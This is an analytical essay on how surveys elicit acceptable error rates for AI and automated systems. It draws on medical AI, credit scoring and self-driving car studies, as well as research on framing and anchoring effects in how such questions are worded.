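There may be good reasons to set a stricter limit for AI. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants excused radiologists' mistakes because to err is human, but most expected technology in healthcare to make none. Two pointed out that an AI system's errors could be systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. This concern is sensible, but a lower average error rate doesn't necessarily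 address it, because the concern is about how failures cluster. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they do as well as people, may also be part of why people want a stricter limit.

The design of the two surveys could explain why the difference was so much smaller in Germany. The Danish staff gave both numbers one after the other, which encourages people to distinguish between them, and the first number may have influenced the second. Each German respondent gave limits for only one of the two.

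### What respondents know and what strictness costs them

People need some idea of current error rates to know whether they are asking for a small improvement or an impossible one, but many have none. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 Australians eligible for screening. Only 19% said they had known that, out of every 10,000 women screened and found clear, eight or nine will be diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Only 16% had known that about 500 in every 10,000 women screened are called back for more tests. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 Americans thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, but "sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in 500.

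Specialists can be unsure too. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 41% felt they had too little experience to judge the current accuracy of AI tools for diagnosing skin cancer.

People's beliefs about current error rates seem to affect the limits they give. In Germany, respondents who expected more errors also accepted more, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43. Telling people the true rate might therefore change their answers. But the interviewers always asked people to estimate the current rate before asking what rate they would accept, so part of the correlation may be due to anchoring, in which one number influences the next number a person gives.

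Even an accurate error rate can mislead someone who doesn't know how common the predicted outcome is. Among 1,000 people in Germany, about 21 default on a debt within a year. A credit score that only just met the respondents' average limits, with error rates of 6%, would correctly flag about 20 of them, but it would also flag 58 people who would have paid. Three out of four flags would be wrong. In the COMPAS research, about 306 in 1,000 offenders reoffended, so the same error rates would produce about 288 correct flags and 42 false ones. People who named similar limits for both systems probably didn't mean to accept such different results, and the interviewers didn't show them these consequences.

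The respondents also set separate limits for misses and false alarms, so being strict about one didn't require them to accept more of the other. With the same system, reducing one usually increases the other. On the simplified curve that Rebitschek and colleagues used, Schufa could cut its misses to 5% only by wrongly flagging about 79% of reliable payers. A smooth bell-curve model with the same AUC gives about 66%. Someone who asks for 5% on both is asking for a better system than the existing one, and would have to say what should happen until somebody builds it.

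Besanson and Todeschini acknowledge a similar weakness in their survey of accuracy at work and at home, which didn't ask what people would pay for accuracy. Researchers can use money to attach a cost. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses the size of participants' bids to measure how errors affect people's use of AI. This doesn't produce an acceptable error rate either, but participants have to change a bid to express a strong dislike of errors.

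People who are asked to set a standard relative to human performance don't need to know current error rates, but they can still demand strictness without giving anything up. *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology* (Canagarajah, Saha and colleagues, 2026) surveyed British professionals, mostly doctors, rather than the public. It asked how well an AI system that predicts treatment outcomes would have to perform, and 175 people answered.

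| Lowest acceptable performance | Share of professionals |
|---|---|
| Better than the best clinician | 20% |
| Equal to the best clinician | 22% |
| Better than the average clinician | 29% |
| Equal to the average clinician | 26% |
| Equal to the worst clinician | 3% |

Taken literally, the answers imply that 42% of respondents would reject a system that predicted outcomes better than every clinician except the best one, even though most patients don't see the best clinician. They may have had other reasons for caution, such as legal liability, which 70% of respondents ranked among their main concerns about AI. Converting the answers into a failure rate would also require measuring how often clinicians are wrong.

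### Zeros and round numbers

Limits can average 6% even if few people said 6%. The German figures for credit scoring let us estimate how many people gave very low answers. Rebitschek and colleagues calculated, for each respondent, what share of flagged people would default if the system only just met that respondent's limits. The average share was 63%. If a respondent accepts two false alarms per 100 reliable payers, the system can wrongly flag about 20 of the 979 reliable payers and correctly flag at most 21 people, so the share can't exceed 52%. Higher limits lower that maximum further. For the average to reach 63%, more than a fifth of respondents must have said zero or one false alarm per 100.

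The true proportion is probably much higher. If 57% had said zero and everyone else 14%, the average limit would be 6% and the average share of correct flags about 63%, which matches the survey, even though nobody would have chosen 6%. The Danish answers for AI were also very uneven, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points around an average of 6.8%. Since nobody can answer below zero, there must have been many low answers and a few high ones.

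An acceptable error rate of zero, taken as a break-even limit, means that no benefit could make up for even a tiny chance of failure. Few people can mean this about credit scores. They probably didn't expect perfection either, because only a few German respondents thought that the algorithms made no errors. Some may have been stating a goal. Others may have felt that calling any number "acceptable" would excuse the harm to the people affected. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of qualitative research, found that some people wanted AI to work "flawlessly", although opinions on the minimum accuracy varied. An interviewer can tell these meanings apart by asking one more question, such as whether the person would stop using the system after a single failure in 10,000 cases.

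Round numbers cause a simpler problem. A question about 100 cases offers nothing between zero and one, so someone who would accept one failure in 500 has to answer either zero, which is impossibly strict, or one, which is five times too lax. Someone who hesitates between 5% and 10% and picks 10% because it is rounder doubles the permitted failures. Asking about 1,000 or 10,000 cases leaves room for smaller rates, but it doesn't make people's preferences more precise.

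### When people have to trade

The gap between the error limits for people and for AI may look different when respondents have to give something up. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of a British eye charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of assessing retinal scans, which varied in who read the scan first, the error rate, the wait for a result and whether anyone checked it. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the rankings of the 181 people who completed the task.

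| Feature | Share of importance | Change | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 34.4% | From 20% to 5% | 1.79 |
| Second reader | 33.6% | From none to a human | 2.55 |
| Speed of result | 21.1% | From four days to one | 0.49 |
| First reader | 10.9% | From AI to a human | 0.02 |

An AI check scored 2.39, almost as much as a human one. So on average, patients cared a lot about errors and checks but hardly at all about whether a human or an AI made the first assessment. Based on these scores, patients would prefer a 20% error rate with a human check to a 5% rate with no check. That would make sense if they took the stated rate to apply to the first assessment and expected the check to catch most of the mistakes.

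The choice of first reader still accounts for 10.9% of the importance, although its average effect is almost zero. The importance shares reflect the size of each person's preferences, so opposite preferences don't cancel out as they do in the average score. Some patients may have wanted a human to read first and others an AI. Some of the 10.9% may also be noise, because the ranking was difficult and about half of the 374 people who responded didn't finish.

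The study doesn't show what error rate patients would accept. They could choose only between 5%, 10% and 20%, and those who ranked 5% first may still have found it too high. The researchers based these levels partly on figures from earlier work, including the 6.8% and 11.3% from the Danish poll. That poll was a quick question at one hospital's morning meeting, and the patients in this study were in another country.

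Other choice tasks show that some people still object to AI when they have to make trade-offs. Pearce and colleagues asked their 802 respondents to choose between breast screening programmes. Relying on AI alone, instead of on two specialists who could see the AI's results, lowered a programme's score by 1.153. The score rose by 0.022 for each percentage point increase in the share of radiologists the AI outperformed. Making up the loss would therefore take an increase of 52 points, but the options covered only 25, from 75% to 100%. About 42% of respondents strongly opposed AI, while another 40% put accuracy first and had no clear objection to AI working alone.

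This doesn't necessarily contradict the macular study. Going from two specialists to AI alone removes both the humans and the second opinion, and the Australians couldn't choose an AI whose work another AI checked. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between hypothetical visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Replacing an AI that was worse than a general practitioner with one that was better than a specialist had a larger effect, 32.5 points. A respondent who can answer only with an error rate can't ask for a clinician or a second check, and may ask for fewer errors instead.

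### When an outright question is useful

Asking outright works best with people who know the system and bear the consequences of both using it and not using it. If an administrator who has watched an agent file expense claims for several months says she would go back to filing them by hand at a failure rate of one in 20, her number reflects a choice she could actually make.

For everyone else, the question needs to supply some of that experience. In the Danish case, researchers could tell respondents that human readers disagree with experts on about 12 in 100 knee X-rays, and that the AI disagrees on 13 but leaves radiologists more time for complicated scans. They could then ask how many errors the AI would have to make before respondents would want humans to take over again. They could ask separately what error rate the hospital should aim for, and the answer may well be zero.

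Developers and regulators can still use answers given without that context to anticipate objections. The German survey shows that many people would consider Schufa's actual error rate unacceptable if they knew it, though it doesn't show that 6% is the right limit for a credit score. An agency that learns this before publishing its error rate can prepare to explain the alternatives and their error rates.

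## Asking how much safer than a person the system must be

When people set a standard relative to human performance, they don't have to name a failure rate. Researchers have studied such standards most closely for self-driving cars. Nearly everyone has some experience with human drivers, and official statistics show how often people die on the roads. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), most safety researchers study how risky people find the cars but neglect how risky they find the human drivers around them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked about both.

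### Comparing two acceptance curves

Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people in China, randomly assigning each to answer about either human-driven or self-driving cars. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, they added 549 people in South Korea, whom interviewers approached in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Everyone first read statistics on road deaths and injuries. The self-driving group also read a description of the cars, which said they would provide daily transport in the future.

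Each person then rated eight levels of fatal risk, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. The possible answers were "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance. For each group, they fitted a line relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of that risk. The Korean lines were

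human-driven cars: A = −0.121 ln(r) − 0.891

self-driving cars: A = −0.096 ln(r) − 0.752

where A is the share who accept and r is the number of deaths per person per year. Making the risk ten times smaller therefore raises acceptance by about 28 percentage points for human-driven cars and 22 for self-driving ones.

Setting A to 0.5 and solving for r gives the risk that half of the respondents would accept. In South Korea this is 10 deaths per million people a year from human-driven cars and 2.2 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.6. In China the limits are 2.1 and 0.5, a ratio of about 4.3. Liu and colleagues conclude that people in both countries want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The ratio depends on how many people have to accept the risk. It is about 3 at 30% acceptance, but at 80% it is 8.7 in South Korea and 6.4 in China. To get those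 last two figures, the researchers had to extend three of the four lines beyond the smallest risk in the survey.

Each person in these surveys rated only one kind of car, so nobody directly asked for a car four or five times as safe. This design avoids a problem with the Danish hospital poll, in which staff gave limits for humans and AI one after the other, but it leaves open whether people would endorse the ratio if they saw it. Liu and colleagues tested this indirectly by describing a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver to 120 Korean students, who rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.61 on a ten-point scale. A second group of students had given 4.62 to a human-driven taxi of average safety, and a third group had given about 4.0 to a self-driving taxi as safe as the human-driven one.

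The match is encouraging but doesn't establish the exact ratio. Making the taxi five times as safe raised its rating by only 0.6 points, and the researchers tested no other level, so a taxi three or ten times as safe might have matched the human driver about as well.

One group of students rated a self-driving taxi of average safety, and another rated an equally safe human driver. The first group trusted the taxi's performance less than the second trusted the driver's, and this lower trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of the taxi's risk. Fear didn't account for that lower acceptance, although it helped explain why they were less willing to ride. Perhaps they didn't believe the safety figure. If so, part of the factor of four to five is a margin for doubt, which could shrink as evidence accumulates.

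### Limits far below the risk people live with

The actual death rate on South Korean roads was 85 per million people a year. That is about eight times the limit that half of the respondents set for human drivers, and 38 times their limit for self-driving cars. Based on the fitted line, only about 24% of South Koreans would accept the present death rate from human drivers. The gaps were larger in China, where the actual rate was about 90 times the limit for human drivers and 376 times the limit for self-driving cars.

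People who need to travel can't refuse the risk of dying on the road as freely as they can in a survey. The national road death rate also includes drunk drivers, motorcyclists and pedestrians, and a careful driver may believe, rightly or wrongly, that her own risk is much lower. She can therefore call the national rate unacceptable and still drive, because she doesn't think her own risk is close to it.

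The gap matters in practice when someone has to use the answers to set a target. Requiring self-driving cars to be 4.6 times as safe as human drivers are now would allow them to cause about 18 deaths per million people a year, while the limit that respondents actually accepted would allow 2.2. In a country of 50 million people, the first target allows about 920 deaths a year and the second 110, compared with 4,250 at the present rate.

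The ratio is probably the better guide, because dividing one limit by the other cancels out anything that made both groups too strict by the same factor, such as the lack of any downside to saying no. Liu and colleagues use both figures. They suggest that four to five times as safe as human drivers might be "tolerable", and reserve "broadly acceptable" for cars dozens or hundreds of times safer than current traffic. They add that they don't intend this scheme for immediate use in regulation.

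### Minimum safety and people's view of their own driving

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked people directly how large a safety margin they wanted. Their first study analysed answers from 1,745 members of a nationally representative US panel. Half said how safe a self-driving car from a company such as Uber would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human driver. Both groups answered on a slider that ran from 0% (an accident rate equal to the average driver's) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

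Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Those who thought they drove more safely than a given level of safety were much less likely to accept a car at that level, and this belief predicted their answers better than age or gender did. Shariff and colleagues attribute the high self-ratings to the better-than-average effect, most people's tendency to consider themselves better than average at many tasks.

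The link makes some sense, because a driver who is safer than the car increases her risk by switching to it. But the question was about a ride-hailing service, where the alternative may well be a driver she doesn't know, whose safety is unrelated to her own.

The first study couldn't quite prove that people overrated themselves, because a few very dangerous drivers can raise the average accident rate so much that most people are safer than average. Only 7% of participants rated themselves less than 10% above average. For everyone's answers to be right, those 7% would need to have accidents at about ten times the average rate, which is unlikely but possible.

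The second study therefore asked 896 people what percentage of US drivers they were safer than. Half of them placed themselves at the 76th percentile or higher, though only about a quarter of drivers can rank that high. As before, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more from both human drivers and self-driving cars.

Both studies also found algorithm aversion. Fewer people would ride in a self-driving car than with a human driver when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. At the lowest safety level, more people would accept the self-driving car, possibly because of a few enthusiasts. In the second study, 19 people would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the least safe 1% of drivers, but only one would ride with a human driver that bad.

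The third study tested whether correcting people's view of their own driving would make them less strict. Shariff and colleagues recruited 1,925 people online and explained the better-than-average effect to half of them, using driving as one of the examples. This lowered people's average rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for human drivers, but had no significant effect on the standard for self-driving cars. Across both groups, participants wanted, on average, a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

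If inflated self-ratings caused the high standard for self-driving cars, lowering them should have lowered the standard. The earlier correlation may have arisen because people gave both answers on similar sliders, one after the other, and someone who favours the upper end of one slider may favour it on the next. Shariff and colleagues concede that self-ratings may have little causal effect on what people demand from self-driving cars.

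Also, not all of the extra safety people demand from machines is necessarily a bias. In an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, which Shariff and colleagues describe, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People seem to mind harm much more when it comes from something that was supposed to protect them, and companies have sold self-driving cars largely on safety. Someone who feels this way can know exactly how often human drivers and machines fail and still want the machine to fail less often. A regulator who regards every road death as equally bad would disagree with that person about values, which statistics could not resolve.

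### What the sliders could record

The first slider recorded a percentage reduction in accidents, while Liu and colleagues report how many times as safe a car must be. A car that avoids a share x of accidents is 1/(1 − x) times as safe:

| Reduction in accidents | Times as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

A car four to five times as safe therefore lies between 75 and 80 on the slider. The bottom half of the slider covers only a doubling of safety, and the last ten points cover everything from ten times as safe to perfection. Someone who moves from 90 to 95 halves the number of accidents the car may have, perhaps without noticing. The slider also started at the average driver, so nobody could say they would accept a slightly worse car, although a person who can't drive might have good reason to.

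Shariff and colleagues suspected that many people had misread this scale as a percentile, which is partly why they used percentiles in the second study. But they kept a worked example based on the size of the risk. In it, the average driver had a 1 in 600 lifetime chance of dying in a crash, and a car 50% safer would reduce this to 1 in 1,200. Participants then had to say what percentage of US drivers the car would have to beat. Someone who wanted the risk halved and followed the example by choosing 50 would have asked for a car no better than the median driver.

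There were smaller problems too. The top of the slider read "Only if it were 100% safe", but a car can be safer than every driver in the country and still crash. The question was about buying a self-driving car, while the slider was about riding in one. The arithmetic was also inconsistent. The example gave a risk of 1 in 660 for a car 10% safer, which multiplies 600 by 1.1, but by that rule a car 50% safer would have a risk of 1 in 900.

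These flaws probably matter less for the comparison between human drivers and self-driving cars, since both groups used the same kind of scale, but they matter a great deal for anyone who wants to set a target. Even a clear percentile is hard to convert into a failure rate, because that requires knowing how often the driver at the 79th percentile crashes. Nobody can measure a rate of fatal crashes for each driver, because even an average driver has only a 1 in 600 chance of dying in a crash over a lifetime.

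### The cost of waiting

Demanding very high safety may lead to more deaths if it delays the introduction of self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises an argument by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute. They modelled 500 scenarios that differed in how quickly people adopted self-driving cars, how quickly the cars improved and how safe other cars became. In all of them, introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long term than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

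In one example, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of US travel after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt the cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

The small initial safety advantage contributes little to this result. The US had about 37,000 road deaths in 2016. If cars 10% safer than human drivers did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent roughly 370 deaths a year. At 90% safer, they would prevent about 3,300. The benefit of an early start comes mostly from the extra years on the road and from the assumption that cars improve faster by driving more. If developers could make the cars just as safe through simulation and supervised testing, waiting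 would lead to fewer extra deaths.

Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. Liu and colleagues give this danger more weight. They expect people to overreact to early crashes, but acknowledge that requiring cars to be four to five times as safe as a human driver could deny them the driving experience they need to become that safe.

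There is some evidence of a backlash against self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, which some attributed partly to fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and end the programmes responsible. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

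However, a bad crash can evidently put one company out of business while the rest of the industry survives. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, increased its driverless mileage in San Francisco from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

The finding that only 11% would ride in a car 10% safer than average also weakens the RAND argument less than it seems to. Kalra and Groves's early scenario already assumes that most people are sceptical at first and that adoption takes decades. Allowing a car to be sold and persuading people to ride in it require different safety targets, and a regulator can permit a car that most people avoid. Pedestrians and others who share the road are a harder case, because they can't opt out of encountering self-driving cars.

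### Comparing the demands with measured safety

By 2026, researchers could compare these demands with real driving. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways.

The main difficulty was that self-driving companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers read the description of each self-driving crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. This test is subjective, but they counted doubtful cases as reportable. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human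 drivers. Its crash rate was 68% lower, which makes it about 3.2 times as safe.

The result can be compared only roughly with the ratios that Liu and colleagues found for each type of harm, averaged over different levels of acceptance, because their respondents lived in Asia and judged risks per person rather than per mile.

| Type of crash | Times as safe: Korean demand | Times as safe: Chinese demand | Times as safe: Waymo, with 95% interval |
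|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.3 (3.1 to 9.1) |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 | Too little driving to tell |

Waymo comes close to the level of safety people demand for minor crashes and appears to exceed it for injuries. The injury figure somewhat overstates how safe the cars are for passengers, because 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo.

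Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of also having none. Fifty million miles is therefore too short a distance to test the demand people feel most strongly about, which concerns deaths.

The human baseline also varies by place. Human drivers had 4.63 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco, so a rule that self-driving cars must be four times as safe would allow 1.16 in Phoenix but only 0.60 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was 1.10 in Phoenix and 1.56 in San Francisco, so it would meet the standard only in Phoenix. Some of the difference between the human baselines may come from reporting rules, since Arizona required police reports for crashes causing $300 of damage and California set the threshold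 at $1,000. A survey that asks people for a standard relative to human drivers therefore has to specify which drivers, where, and how their crashes were counted.

Teoh and colleagues add that a car isn't necessarily "safe" because it crashes less often than human drivers do, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A respondent who takes "a human" to mean a sober, attentive driver will set a stricter standard than the researchers think.

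In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complained that people had expected self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record. The surveys support only part of this, because although people do demand more from machines, most of the Koreans who rated human-driven cars found the human record unacceptable too.

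### Why riders don't speak for everyone

Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier. This growth may seem to show that the public has accepted the cars' present failure rate, whatever people say in surveys.

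Ridership can't show how much safer than a human driver people need a driverless taxi to be. It counts rides rather than people, and one commuter can take forty a month. Riders may not know the crash rate, and may care more about the price, the wait or having the car to themselves. Otway and Cohen objected to inferring acceptable risk from accident records because people choose according to the risk they think they are taking, and the same objection applies to ridership.

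Riders are also a self-selected group. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that 7% of 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026 had ridden in a self-driving car. The share was higher among people aged 25 to 44 (12.8%) than among those 65 and over (1.1%), and higher among men (10.2%) than among women (4.1%). People with graduate degrees and high incomes were also much more likely to have ridden.

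Among those who had ridden, about 72% said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. Riding may well reassure people, but the figures would be the same if rides changed nobody's mind and people who were already comfortable were about eight times as likely as others to take one. People who found the risk unacceptable mostly didn't ride, so a target based on riders' views would leave out the people with the strictest safety standards.

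Comparing places reduces this problem, because few people choose a city for its robotaxis. In a survey of more than 3,000 consumers, described in Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. But Waymo chose those cities, and their residents may have been keener on new technology before robotaxis arrived.

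The same survey shows how much the answer depends on who bears the risk. Only about 30% of parents within the service areas, and 12% elsewhere, would let their children ride in a robotaxi. People also want things other than a safety margin. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and those who had already ridden were just as likely to want this as those who hadn't.

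Researchers could use new robotaxi launches to separate the effect of riding on how safe people say the cars must be from differences between people who choose to ride and those who don't. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Waymo began gradually opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to some of the tens of thousands of people who had signed up. Those who signed up are a favourable sample. Researchers could instead survey a random sample of residents before a launch, offer free rides to half of them, and ask everyone again a few months later how safe the cars need to be.

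## How wording, starting numbers and small probabilities change the answer

A car that has 80% fewer crashes than a human driver is also five times as safe. Someone with a settled view of how safe a self-driving car should be would set the same standard under either wording. Psychologists have found that answers often change with the form of a question, even when the facts stay the same. Some of these changes are small, but others could make a reliability target several times stricter or laxer.

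### Success rates and failure rates

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same facts differently. Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known example in 1981, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and another with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

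Two groups faced the same choice between a certain option and a risky one, but the wording differed. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that about 70% chose the certain option when the wording was about lives saved, but only about 20% did when it was about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets. With "saved", the reference point is 600 deaths, while with "die" it is everyone being alive. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they might avoid a loss.

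The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. When 36 teams repeated the experiment, they found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. Gaines adapted the problem to COVID-19 restrictions, put it to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020, and found a gap of only about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. His study is an exception, since most of the 11 other estimates he collected from the pandemic were at least as large as the 36 teams' result.

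Part of the original effect also came from incomplete wording. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the description of the risky programme gives both good and bad outcomes. But DeKay (2026) tested complete descriptions in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* and found that the effect remained.

In the disease problem, people choose between a certain option and a risky one. A reliability question is usually simpler and describes a single system, for example as "99% correct" or "1 in 100 wrong". This simpler kind of framing also changes judgements in medicine. In an experiment by Levin and colleagues, people rated a treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate.

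The evidence for AI is weaker. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 university students did a made-up medical task. They classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The advice was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

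| What students read | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong | Average estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 27% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 35% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 22% |

The averages are consistent with Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing errors protects people better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant at any stage of the task. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group that read nothing, and only in the second half of the assisted trials. Oddly, the last column shows that students who read the favourable wording thought the AI made the most mistakes. Their estimates varied much more than the other groups', so a few students may have entered the share of correct answers by mistake.

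Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether positive or negative wording matters. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues found that people used a letter-spotting aid differently depending on whether it was described as "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". Kim and Song used the same percentages in a survival exercise and found no difference between the wordings, although people who saw either figure trusted the AI less than people who saw none. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a driving-simulator experiment with 30 people, which described either a system's chance of success or its chance of failure, using words such as "relatively high" instead of numbers. Average trust did not differ significantly between the positive wording (3.47 out of 5) and the negative wording (3.56).

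These experiments were mostly too small to rule out a modest effect. They measured how much people trusted or followed a system, and none measured what failure rate people would accept. Researchers could cheaply test whether wording changes that rate with a survey that asks half of respondents how many of 1,000 jobs an agent may get wrong, and the other half how many it must get right. If the first group's average is 20 and the second's is 990, the second wording has halved the number of permitted failures from 20 to 10.

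Giving both figures ("990 right and 10 wrong") is sensible because readers don't have to work out either one, but it may not produce an answer halfway between those people give when they see only one figure. Gaines tested a third version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, and more people chose the certain option with it than with either of the other two.

Percentages of correct answers also make large improvements look small when reliability is already high. An increase from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny, but it removes nine in ten failures. The improvement is obvious when it is described as a drop from 10 failures in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A question about a reliability target should therefore include the number of failures, even if it also gives the number of successes.

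### Starting numbers

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. It has two main explanations. People may start from that number and stop adjusting too soon, or considering whether the number could be right may bring to mind reasons why it might be. Either process could affect answers to a question about failure rates, because most people have no figure of their own to start from.

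Health economists have measured the effect in a task that resembles setting a maximum acceptable risk. In a time trade-off, people choose between ten years in poor health and a shorter time in full health. The researcher varies the shorter time until the two seem equally good. Someone who considers seven healthy years as good as ten years with a condition gives that condition a value of 0.7. Full health has a value of 1, death has a value of 0, and conditions that people consider worse than death have negative values.

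The researcher has to offer some number of healthy years first, and the theory doesn't specify that number. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, randomly assigned 484 members of a Norwegian internet panel to 11 first offers, from 0 to 10 healthy years. Both options also began with ten extra years of full health, which people could trade away if they thought a condition was worse than death. Each person valued eight conditions, and the offer rose or fell by a year at a time until the person was indifferent or switched to the other option.

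Each additional year in the first offer raised the final answer by about 0.19 years. The average value of the eight conditions therefore differed by 0.19 between the lowest and highest starting points, a large difference given that the average value was only 0.24. These figures exclude 73 people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task, such as those who rated the mildest condition as worse than the most severe. With everyone included, the difference was 0.37.

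A second experiment used the standard British procedure, which starts by offering immediate death as the alternative to ten years in poor health. The average value was −0.08 (slightly worse than death) among people who started there, but 0.31 (clearly better than death) among those first offered five healthy years. Much of this gap came from people who seemed not to understand the task. Without them, the averages were 0.28 and 0.36.

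The starting point had little effect on the order of the eight conditions or on the distances between them. If the same is true of failure rates, an anchored survey can still show that people want fewer failures from a medical system than from a travel agent, even if neither figure is reliable.

Anchoring also affects more familiar choices. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, asked 320 people in six European countries about renting a flat. Participants had to find the rent at which a drop from €1,500 to that rent was worth as much to them as a further drop to €700. Some first considered low rents of €860 and €1,020, and others considered high rents of €1,340 and €1,180. On a scale from 0 for the lowest rent to 1 for the highest, the average answer was 0.42 after low starting rents and 0.49 after high ones, a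 difference of about €56. For commute length, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45.

Sun and colleagues tested two remedies. One group saw no starting number, and two others saw a counter-anchor, meaning a low number followed by a high one or the reverse. For rent, all three groups gave midpoints between 0.43 and 0.46, so both remedies seem to have helped. The results for commuting were less clear. The counter-anchored averages were 0.39 and 0.40, no higher than the average after low numbers alone, and the differences among the five groups fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also excluded 84 of the 440 people they recruited because their answers made no sense, so elaborate procedures may not work well with the public.

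Some economists have doubted that anchoring affects real preferences at all. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, with real money at stake, and those with higher digits offered more. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis later ran a very similar experiment with six products and found no effect for any of them.

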